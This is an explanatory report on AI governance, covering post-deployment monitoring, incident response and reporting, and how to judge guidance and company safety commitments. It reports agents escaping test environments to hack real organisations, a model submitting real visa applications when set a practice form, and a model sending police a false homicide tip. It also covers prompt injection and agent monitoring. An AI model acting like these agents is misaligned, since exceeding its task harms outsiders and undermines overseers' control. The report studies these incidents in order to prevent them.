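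NIST concludes from the proof that red teams should search constantly for new adversarial prompts, developers should update the guardrails against each one found, and organisations should prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than they are worth. NIST contrasts this with a "one and done" approach, in which a company tests its defences before launch and then leaves them alone.

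Fast updates can discourage attacks on an AI system even if it can still be broken. Suppose a criminal spends $20,000 finding a new way past an email assistant's defences, and makes $1,000 on average from each firm attacked with it. If the method works on 100 firms before the supplier blocks it, the criminal makes a profit of $80,000. If the supplier blocks it after ten firms, the criminal loses $10,000 and has little reason to look for another method.

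On the same figures, the policy could fail against a foreign intelligence service, which may be willing to pay $20,000 for one particular client's files. The cost of finding a new method can also fall, because attackers can automate the search and a prompt that works on one model often works on others. A supplier would then have to find and fix weaknesses faster just to keep the criminal's profit from rising.

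The accountancy firm can't afford a red team and depends on its supplier for updates, so its own job is mostly to limit the damage from attacks. The permissions in the table should largely confine a successful attack to one person's mailbox instead of all 40.

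## Monitoring systems in use and handling incidents

A field test covers a few weeks and a limited group of people. After launch, the developer can replace the model, customers ask questions the test didn't include, and staff get used to the system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-4, explains why even rigorous testing before release isn't enough. The section on testing covered some of the reasons: controlled settings leave out much of real use, a model's answers vary, and some models recognise when they are being tested. A model in use also works alongside servers, filters and other tools, which can change or fail separately.

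### What to watch, and who can see it

Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted what people monitor into six categories, which the lending bank could apply like this:

| Category | Example at the bank | Who is best placed to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Serious errors in a weekly sample of summaries | Bank |
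| Operational | Outages and slow responses | Bank and developer |
| Human factors | The share of planted errors that officers catch | Bank |
| Security | Hidden instructions in applicants' documents | Bank and developer |
| Compliance | Refusal letters whose reasons don't match the file | Bank |
| Large-scale impacts | One community losing access to credit | Bank, regulators and outside researchers |

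The last column is only a reasonable guess, because Rao and colleagues list who should monitor as an unsettled question. No single party sees enough to monitor a system alone. A developer doesn't know how a bank uses its model unless the bank says so, and the bank may not know what the developer has changed. Sharing logs would help, but they can contain personal data that the bank may not legally pass on. When employees use AI through personal accounts, nobody sees much.

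Human factors came up proportionally more among workshop participants than in the papers, and Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected the subject. The failure that mattered most at the lending bank was in this category, since officers gradually stopped checking.

### What still lacks a method

AI 800-4 mainly lists problems, so deployers won't find a monitoring procedure in it. Participants said they had no standards to monitor against and often didn't know what to measure. One found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

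Another complained that people ignore uncertainty in monitoring results. Suppose the bank reads 200 summaries a week and normally finds serious errors in 2% of them, or four. It decides to investigate whenever it finds eight or more. Chance alone will produce that many in about one week in twenty, so the bank should expect two or three false alarms a year. If the true error rate doubled to 4%, the bank would investigate in only slightly more than half of weeks. A larger sample would improve both figures, but staff would have to read more summaries.

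Monitoring is hard to do at scale. People can't keep up with a system that handles thousands of conversations an hour, and a second model that grades the first can make mistakes too. Suppliers also add features faster than some deployers can work out how to monitor them.

Learning from other organisations' failures is also hard, because public databases of AI incidents use different criteria and, according to participants, incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A fault that embarrasses a famous company is therefore more likely to be recorded than one that costs a thousand people $20 each without making the news.

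### The May 2026 workshop

On 14 May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere to discuss what to do when an AI system fails. It published the findings in November as IR 8621. NIST's notice of the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), gives the report's scope as attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The report covers gaps in preparedness and response, and the roles of the organisations involved.

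Few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures, according to the slides for the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), which were presented at the workshop by In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. Hengesbaugh (2026) similarly wrote in *Thought for the week* in October that not many had updated their response plans for AI. Both are probably right, but these are practitioners' impressions, and In-Q-Tel was promoting its own guidebook.

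The responsibilities of developers, deployers and users are also unclear. NIST lists clarifying them as future work, along with evidence collection and information sharing. If 400 shops use the same model and each gets two odd complaints in the same week, every shop may dismiss them as flukes, while the developer, which could see the pattern, does not hear about them. If the model is at fault, a shop can stop using it, but only the developer can fix it for everyone.

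NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its general guidance on responding to cyber incidents, which it last revised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). According to NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, a second workstream will produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, particularly where they harm national security or public safety. Neither workstream seems to cover everyday malfunctions, such as a chatbot that misquotes a price.

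### The October 2026 practices

NIST, the NSA and CISA moved faster on a narrower problem, publishing ten voluntary practices in mid-October for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments over the summer and hacked real organisations and websites.

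NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that let highly capable agents work on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say that it may also apply to deployers of such agents. They divide the practices into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
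| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence; 6. Limit the damage and stop what the agents are doing |
| Recover | 7. Check that containment works, and improve it, before letting agents run again |
| Report | 8. Work with the people and organisations affected; 9. Notify government; 10. Inform the public |

Much of the preparation is ordinary security work, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and having a quick way to stop it. The agencies also want developers to run drills, set up a channel for outsiders to report problems, and work with independent auditors. They advise building controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them.

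The fourth practice, on checking the monitors, may be the hardest for developers to follow. The agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to watch an agent, but METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that this is close to what the industry does. There is too much data for people to read. According to Johnson, experts favour combining human oversight, technical controls and AI monitoring.

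After an incident, developers should use tamper-resistant logs to reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report, as summarised in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The agencies also want executives who know the risks to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

### Control incidents, near-misses and severity

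The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits the operator set for their task or for human oversight. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a system or its information, though the same event can be both kinds of incident.

Hoefer gives an example that seems to fit only the first kind. During testing, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

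"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If hidden text in an email makes an assistant forward tax files, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so they don't count the injection as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction is sensible because the remedies differ, but investigators often can't make it on the first day. A company that waits to find out which kind of incident it has could lose time it needs to contain it.

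A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. For example, a tester might notice that an agent had mistakenly been given access to a payment account and remove the access before the agent used it. Near-misses are useful because they reveal weak controls before anyone gets hurt, and they are usually more common than incidents.

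The agencies ask each organisation to set its own severity criteria and to score both incidents and near-misses. They name two factors, the actions the agent took and the degree of impact on internal or external systems, but leave severity scores to future work. Two developers could therefore score the visa applications very differently. One that gave most weight to damage might call them minor, while one more concerned with the boundary crossed might call them serious, because the model acted on a live government site. Until companies share a scale, adding up their incidents will be a poor way to tell whether AI is getting safer.

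### Who hears about an incident

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments so that everyone learns, while incident reporting is formal notice to a designated authority about a qualifying event. The October practices mostly support information sharing, with channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA for both incidents and near-misses.

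The White House has been more demanding. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the reporting process. For now, companies decide how, when and what to report, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote at the end of November in *AI Goes Off Script*.

A request to report incidents "immediately" also doesn't cover the time before they are discovered, which was most of the delay in one recent case. In July an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, nearly all of which passed before the company knew. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have made little difference, but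 better monitoring could have shortened the delay by weeks.

Mandatory reporting has gaps as well. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the kind of event the October practices address, did not meet California's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to state officials cited in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, a think tank. GovAI also points out that the EU's regime doesn't require an independent outside investigation. A separate US rule will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule was due in September, but Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on 10 November that it was still awaiting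 White House review. It probably wouldn't cover the visa applications anyway, since they weren't a cyber intrusion.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) objects to focusing incident reporting on frontier developers. By early 2026 people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and anyone can run an open model without its developer knowing. The paper calls for independent reporting that also covers these tools and models. This seems right for ordinary harm, most of which will happen at deployers, but somebody would have to read far more reports.

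Companies also have a reason to keep reports vague because, as Hoefer notes, a candid account of what failed and when engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher. US aviation has partly solved this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence. The regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. AI developers have no equivalent protection, so they may well keep their most candid reports internal.

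### A chatbot with the wrong refund terms

Most incidents are much duller than an escaped agent. Suppose an online shoe shop has a support chatbot, built on a developer's model, that handles 1,500 conversations a day. About 300 concern refunds, and 90 of those are about sale items. Customers can return anything within 30 days. (The shop and its figures are invented.)

At the May workshop, Saul (2026), who runs Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, recommended listing the accounts a system uses, mapping its data, documenting how it fails, and drawing up one decision tree for containment. The tree should show what the organisation can isolate without stopping its business, and the consequences of doing nothing. To prepare for incidents, the shop worked out that its staff could take over 300 refund conversations a day, which at five minutes each is 25 hours of work, but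 not all 1,500.

It also wrote down what triggers escalation. At level 1, after one confirmed wrong answer about refunds, the support manager investigates by the next morning. At level 2, after a second confirmed case or any failure in a daily test of 40 refund questions, staff take over all refund conversations within an hour. At level 3, if customers may have lost money, a director and a lawyer join the response, because the shop may be liable for what its chatbot says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund.

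| Time | What happens | What the shop records |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The developer's new model version goes live | Both version numbers and the time |
| Monday 15:20 | A customer complains that the chatbot called sale boots non-returnable; a support worker confirms the error (level 1) | The conversation, the model version and the shop documents that the chatbot consulted |
| Tuesday 08:00 | The chatbot fails six of the 40 test questions, all about sale items, after passing every one before the update (level 2) | Questions, answers and the previous day's results |
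| Tuesday 08:30 | The incident owner moves refund conversations to staff | Who decided, when and why |
| Tuesday 11:00 | A search of the logs finds 54 customers who got the wrong terms (level 3) | The list, the search method and what it could have missed |
| Wednesday | The shop writes to all 54, gives them 30 more days, and informs the developer | The messages and any replies |
| Thursday | Staff find the cause | The experiments that confirmed it |
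| Friday | The chatbot passes 200 new questions about sale items, and the director approves a restart | Results, approval and residual risk |

The wrong answers come from an old page in the shop's document collection, which says that sale items are final. The previous model relied on the current page, but the new model sometimes quotes the old page. Staff confirm this by testing both models with and without the old page. Only the new model with the old page gives wrong answers, so the developer's update and the shop's outdated page both contributed. If the report listed only the model update as the cause, nobody would delete the page.

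Only one of the 54 customers complained. The others presumably believed the chatbot, so complaints are a poor way to detect wrongful refusals. Reading 20 random conversations from that day would have given the shop about a 52% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. Reading 20 refund conversations instead would have raised that chance to 98%.

This wasn't a control incident under the October definition, because the chatbot gave bad information but took no significant action outside its task. The incident would have been closer to one if the chatbot had been able to change orders and had cancelled returns that customers had already booked. The shop doesn't have to notify the authorities under the AI Act's rules on serious incidents, because a refund chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system. The shop still follows the same five stages, since they work just as well for a small fault.

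Even after the chatbot passes 200 questions, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, or about one wrong answer a day about sale items. The shop therefore reads 20 conversations about sale items every day for two weeks before it closes the report.

The final version records a mistake in the shop's plan. Just over 17 hours passed between the first complaint and containment. If conversations arrived evenly, about 39 of the 54 customers got their wrong answer in that time. The daily test would have caught the fault on Monday morning if the shop had run it as soon as the model changed. The shop now runs the test as soon as it gets a new version, and it has asked the developer for a week's notice of updates. The report also lists seven customers who never replied and the refunds they may still be owed.

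## Judging the text of guidance and whether organisations carry it out

The shoe shop improved its plan because it found a 17-hour delay in its own records. Officials who write guidance rarely see such records from the organisations that use it. They, like anyone else, can still judge the text in a few hours, but it is much harder to find out which organisations follow it and how thoroughly.

### Six questions about the text

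Six questions cover most of what can be wrong with a guidance document:

1. Is it clear which organisations and systems it covers?
2. Does each practice name who should act and what they should do?
3. Could an outsider check whether they did it?
4. What evidence is there that the practice works?
5. What does it cost to follow?
6. How often does the issuer revise it, and does anyone explain the changes?

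The second and third questions usually matter most, because an organisation can claim to follow almost any text that does badly on them. The UK's AI security code does well on the second because it says whether developers, system operators or data custodians should act. An outsider couldn't use NIST's framework to tell the lending bank's bias test from a much weaker one, so it does poorly on the third.

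There is often little evidence for practices as new as those in NIST AI 800-1. Issuers would help readers by at least marking which practices have been tested and which are only sensible guesses.

DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) gives some cost figures for the UK code. In it, 48 firms that sell AI security services estimated what one customer pays each year for their most popular ones. Of 236 services, 35% cost nothing and 37% cost £50,000 or more. These prices hardly support DSIT's conclusion that cost was less likely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations, since a small developer that needed two of the expensive services would pay at least £100,000 a year.

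Nearly four years passed between NIST's framework and the draft of version 2.0, which is slow for AI. But if organisations revise a document often, readers lose track of what changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some commitments in AI companies' published safety frameworks had weakened over time without clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell weakening from sensible updating unless the company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them.

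### A vague clause and a checkable one

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These are company promises rather than guidance, but their text raises the same problems. In the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing research and privacy, protecting children and managing risks. In the fourth, they promise to offer bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses in their AI systems, or to include AI in their existing bug bounty programmes.

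| Question | "Protecting children" | Bug bounties |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Could mean the images a model makes or the children who chat with it | Weaknesses in the company's AI systems |
| Actor and action | The company; no particular action | The company; start a bounty, contest or prize, or extend an existing programme |
| Outside check | A matter of opinion | Look for the programme and its rules online |
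| Evidence | None cited | None cited |
| Cost | Open-ended | The company sets its own budget |
| Revision | No schedule | No schedule |

Another problem with both clauses is that, read literally, they don't cover the models that people were already using. The first seven companies made their promises only for models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. For the companies that signed in September 2023, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own best.

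Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on both clauses. On protecting children, they gave Meta the point for working with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited any constructive step because the text gave no way to weigh one practice against another. On bounties, eight of the 16 companies scored zero. The public can use that result, for example to ask those eight companies where their programmes are.

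A checkable clause can still be weak. A company that offered a single $100 prize would arguably satisfy the clause on bounties. Numbers and deadlines help prevent this. For example, the UK's Software Security Code of Practice includes giving customers one year's notice before support for a product ends, and customers can check whether they received it.

Wang and colleagues advise drafters to state the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, to aim each commitment at companies in a position to act on it, and to build in a way for the public to verify it. One of their suggestions is a report from each company six months after it signs. On that advice, "protecting children" could become something like this:

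> By 1 March every year, each company that offers a chatbot to the public will publish the share of test conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm to an account registered to a child, and will explain how it ran the test.

This clause covers much less than the original, so a drafter would need several like it. But a company would find it hard to hide that it had ignored one.

### From knowing about guidance to acting on it

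"Uptake" can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence. The lending bank from the earlier sections shows the difference:

| Kind of uptake | Evidence that shows it | At the lending bank |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | A survey of a random sample | The chief risk officer has heard of the NIST framework |
| Stated adoption | Public statements, contracts, answers to questionnaires | The bank's website says it uses the framework |
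| Actual practice | Logs, test results, inspections | Staff plant errors every week and record how many the officers catch |
| Changed decisions | Dated records from before and after | The bank switched off recommendations for irregular incomes after its bias test |

People often treat awareness of guidance as evidence that organisations follow it, and claims to follow it as evidence of what they actually do. Figures from ordinary cyber security show how much these measures can differ. Cyber Essentials is a UK scheme that certifies organisations for having basic protections in five areas, such as firewalls and software updates. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 17% of UK businesses had heard of the scheme and 5% said they adhered to it, but 24% reported having controls in all five areas.

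More businesses had the controls than had heard of the scheme, so at least 7% of businesses must have got them some other way, although an outside IT provider that knew the scheme may have set some of them up. Counting certificates would badly underestimate how many businesses follow good practice, but the scheme can't be credited with all 24% either.

DSIT's interviewers also read out a list of government campaigns and documents, and 58% of businesses recognised at least one. Of those, 38% said they had changed something as a result (about 22% of all businesses), and 46% said they had done nothing. Recognition had risen from 38% the year before, probably in part because DSIT had added two codes to the list. Prompting also makes a big difference, as only 1% of businesses named the National Cyber Security Centre when interviewers simply asked where they got their advice.

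### What surveys show about AI

The figures for AI are rougher. The baseline is DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024). Interviewers phoned businesses in January and February 2024, before the government had published a draft of its AI security code. Of 239 businesses using AI, 40% said they had security practices specifically for it, 47% said they had none and 13% didn't know.

Some of the answers behind the 40% figure are doubtful. Among businesses that had such practices or planned to, 29% couldn't say what they were. The most common answer, from 27%, was "firewalls for AI". DSIT also warns that the full sample of 350 isn't representative, because it deliberately included many medium and large firms.

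In the breaches survey, which ran from August to December 2025, 24% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI had practices for managing its security risks. The earlier figure of 40% covers only businesses already using AI. A firm that is still considering AI has little reason to have secured it, so the lower figure doesn't show that security got worse.

In late 2025, 21% of businesses were using AI and 31% were in the wider group. If all the businesses with security practices were already using AI, the share among users would be about 35% (24% × 31 ÷ 21). The larger firms in the 2024 sample could easily account for the remaining difference. The two surveys therefore provide almost no evidence about the trend, and DSIT did not ask in either survey whether businesses followed its AI security code.

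The 2026 market study did cover the code, but its respondents were 50 firms that sell AI security services. Of these, 92% knew the code. Half mentioned it unprompted when asked which guidelines they refer to in creating or selling services, but only 16% said they refer to it when dealing with clients. Those who knew the code rated its expected influence on their work at an average of 6.1 out of 10. Some thought it only confirmed what they already did, and others found its wording too general to implement.

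These firms make money when customers worry about AI security, so they are probably more aware of the code than other organisations are. The study is more useful on gaps in the market. For example, 27% of the firms offered nothing to help customers dispose of data and models properly, which the code's last principle covers.

The evaluation survey for DSIT's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025), a code for company boards, is a better model for tracking uptake. DSIT asks separately about accessing, understanding and implementing the code, and invites answers from organisations that haven't implemented it. The government would need to rewrite a code that most respondents had read but few understood, whereas a rewrite would probably achieve little if most understood the code but few implemented it.

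The survey's weakness is that respondents choose themselves. An organisation has to find the survey's web page, and the breaches survey found that only 16% of businesses had heard of this code. DSIT could ask a random sample of AI developers and deployers the same questions every year. It could also ask those who say they follow the code to describe the last thing they changed because of it.

### A simulated test of the NIST framework

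In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) investigated why an organisation that knows a framework might get little out of it, something surveys don't explain. They had a language model, GPT-5.5, play staff at a lender who had to apply the NIST framework to a problem.

They used four roles: a top executive, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager and the owner of the AI system. The two deployments were a conventional model that scores loan risk and a language-model assistant for the staff who assess applications, much like the lending bank's. They also wrote three hard cases: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, and staff who had gradually come to rely too much on the system. The model answered each of the 24 combinations five times, giving 120 responses.

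A language model then scored every response against a fixed set of criteria. "Governance value" meant that the proposed work would help the organisation notice, decide or correct something, beyond producing documents. "Risk reduction" also required a concrete way for the work to make harm less likely or less serious. The model separately rated how well the framework fitted the system as people actually used it.

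| Full marks for | Scoring model | Language-model assistant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance value | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 57 of 120 |
| Risk reduction | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 | 22 of 120 |
| Fit with the system | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 93 of 120 |

All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into work for that role and identifying who was responsible for what. But top executives got full marks for governance value in 30 of 30 responses, line executives in 18, middle managers in 6 and system owners in 3. Simons and Broniatowski's explanation is that the people closest to a system often see a problem first but lack the authority to pause the system or pay for a fix.

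The worst result was for the case in which staff relied too much on a language-model assistant. The framework fitted the system fully in 16 of 20 responses, but none of the 20 got full marks for reducing risk. Over-reliance by staff also made the lending bank's safeguards fail.

A language model both played the staff and scored their answers, so the results are not evidence of how often real lenders fail. The reported p-values, mostly below one in a million, show only that the model answered differently when the prompt changed. Some results also follow partly from the scoring rules. A response could get full marks for governance value only if it reached someone with authority, which is easy for an executive. The scorer could credit risk reduction only in responses that already had governance value, which helps explain why all 22 successes had both.

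Simons and Broniatowski say they weren't trying to predict how real people would behave. They acknowledge that the study was a simulation, covered a single industry with two simplified systems, and used a scoring method that nobody has validated. They also argue that the test was lenient, because the simulated staff knew their organisation unusually well. It was lenient about knowledge, but a real middle manager can also walk into an executive's office or refuse to sign something, which one written answer doesn't capture. As a next step, they suggest repeating the exercise with real teams and several scorers.

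The study is still a good source of questions. It recommends that NIST's implementation guidance connect each activity to the decision it improves, the person who interprets the result and someone with the authority to act. The lending bank could apply this to its weekly count of planted errors. If the count goes to a branch manager who can't limit the officers' workload, it doesn't work as a safeguard.

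### Scoring companies against their promises

Frontier developers are few enough for researchers to examine one by one. Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of each one. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, so the agreement rate is a rough measure of how vague the text was.

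OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The average across all 16 companies was 53%, and Apple, which signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where 11 scored zero. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is consistent with its other figures.) They did best on watermarking, averaging 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

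At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. This promise was easier to check than earlier ones in one respect, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories had not published one.

Stelling and colleagues scored the text of 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 35%. Many frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and they often left unclear who would make the final decision. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall isn't due to the limits of current science.

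The broadest scoring is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators.

| Scoring | What it measures | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of keeping the 2023 commitments | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
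| Stelling and colleagues | How much a company's framework commits it to | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices overall, in the experts' judgement | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |

Anthropic scored 80%, 34% and a C+ in these three assessments. The results are consistent, because a company can publish evidence for most of a short list of promises and still fall far below the standards of the nuclear industry. But a company that advertised its 80% and a critic who quoted the 34% would each mislead people unless they explained what the number measured.

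The index also has indicators that some readers would reject. One is whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe, but endorsing that statement is more a policy position than a safety practice.

### Silence, selective disclosure and paper compliance

All three scorings rely largely on what companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found insufficient evidence, although most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish any. A company with strong security that it doesn't disclose would therefore score the same as a company with none. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

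Disclosure may also affect the ranking. The institute sent all nine companies a questionnaire, and the five that answered took the top five places. Perhaps careful companies are more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more to credit and is itself an indicator. xAI, which had answered before, didn't answer this time and fell from fourth place to seventh. The ranking alone can't show how much of that fall was due to worse practice and how much to not answering.

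A company that does answer can still choose what to reveal. If it runs ten tests and describes only the six that went well, it may mislead readers without saying anything false. Readers can partly guard against this by asking for a list of all the tests the company planned before it saw any results.

Paper compliance means producing the documents that guidance asks for without changing anything else. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that it is tempting because meetings, dashboards and policies are the most visible parts of a framework and the easiest to adopt, while restricting a system's use or delaying a launch costs money. Insurance can also encourage paper compliance. One charity told DSIT that it had never found Cyber Essentials very useful but was considering the higher level of certification because insurers increasingly ask for it.

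Making companies' frameworks legally enforceable can make their text worse. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to promise as little as possible, as vaguely as possible. Lawmakers can reduce this incentive by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU does in its code of practice.

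Companies can also withdraw a promise. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if they approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) called this a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Anyone scoring companies should keep old versions of their pledges, because checking each company only against its current text would miss such changes.

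### What an audit adds and what it costs

An independent auditor can choose what to look at. Suppose the lending bank says that a second officer reviews every refusal of an applicant with an irregular income, but 5% of these refusals actually go out without a review. If the bank picks the files it shows to outsiders, it can pick complete ones. An auditor who picks files at random will probably find the problem:

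chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − share of files with a gap)^(number of files checked)

If 5% of refusals lacked a review, an auditor who checked 59 files would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.95^59). If only 1% lacked a review, the auditor would need 299 files for the same chance. At 20 minutes a file, checking 59 files takes about 20 hours and checking 299 takes about 100. Much of the price therefore depends on how rare a failure the buyer wants to catch. The auditor's invoice doesn't include the time the bank's staff spend finding files and answering questions.

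Auditors can also check things that a company shouldn't publish. Wang and colleagues point out that publishing full details of how a developer protects its model's weights could help a thief. An auditor could inspect those protections in confidence and publish only the conclusion. The public would learn more from that than from a score of zero given because the company disclosed nothing.

Some buyers already distinguish between self-reported security and security tested by outsiders. The higher level of Cyber Essentials includes an outside technical assessment. One large property business told DSIT that it now requires this level from new suppliers because trained auditors test their systems and "it's not just self-reported". Only 2% of UK businesses say they have reached the higher level, against 5% for the basic one. For some firms, the audit fee would be less than the cost of preparing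 for the audit. A manufacturer said its machines rely on old software that wouldn't comply with even the basic level, so it would have to replace or isolate the machines first.

A company usually chooses and pays the firm that audits it, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies whether their outside evaluators have financial ties to them, have a role in their governance or depend heavily on them commercially. Checks inside companies are weak as well. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read scored zero on the involvement of internal audit.

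Audits also depend on how specific the guidance is. An auditor can check the clause on bug bounties by reading the bounty rules and seeing whether the company paid people who reported real flaws and then fixed those flaws. For "protecting children", the auditor can do little more than confirm that a policy exists.

A small deployer that can't afford an audit could instead ask its supplier to describe one decision the supplier changed because of the guidance, and to show a dated record of the original plan. A good supplier may have changed nothing because it was already doing everything the guidance asks, but it should then be able to produce test results or logs from that earlier work.

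## Judging whether guidance reduces harm

A supplier's dated records can show that guidance changed one of its decisions, but not that anyone was safer as a result. Guidance has to work through several steps before it reduces harm, and any of them can fail. For the accountancy firm with the email assistant and the UK's AI security code, the steps are:

| Step | At the accountancy firm | What would break it |
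|---|---|---|
| The government publishes guidance and the organisation learns of it | A partner reads the code | Nobody at the firm hears of it |
| The organisation changes what it does | The firm requires approval for every email that leaves it | The change costs too much, or the firm only writes a policy |
| The change produces a working safeguard | Staff reject emails that an attacker has triggered | Staff click "yes" without reading |
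| The safeguard prevents harm or makes it smaller | Fewer clients' tax files leak | Attackers start phoning staff instead |

If the firm would have required approval anyway, its clients are just as safe, but the code deserves no credit for it.

The number of firms that the code affects shrinks quickly at each step between learning of it and following it. Suppose that 1,000 firms use such assistants and that, without the code, 5% of them would leak files in a year, for a total of 50 leaks. If 400 firms learn of the code, 100 of those require approval because of it, and staff at 60 of those 100 really check, the code prevents 5% of 60, or three leaks. Preventing three leaks is worthwhile, but chance alone could easily move the yearly total by 14 in either direction, so nobody would see the benefit in national figures.

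In ordinary cyber security, guidance often seems to fail at the point where organisations have to act on it. Hinton (2026), in *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses*, reports that 88% of incidents at large UK organisations came through four familiar routes, such as phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. The NCSC has advised on all four for years and says the tools to close them already exist. But the 88% covers only incidents that happened, so it can't show how many attacks the advice stopped.

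### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The effect of guidance is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so evaluators estimate it from organisations that didn't follow the guidance. But organisations usually choose whether to follow it, and careful ones probably have fewer incidents anyway.

A randomised trial is the best way to deal with self-selection. A government can't publish guidance to only half the country, but it can offer randomly chosen firms help with following it. Evaluators then compare the firms that were offered help with those that weren't. They have to include firms that declined the offer, because comparing only those that accepted would reintroduce self-selection.

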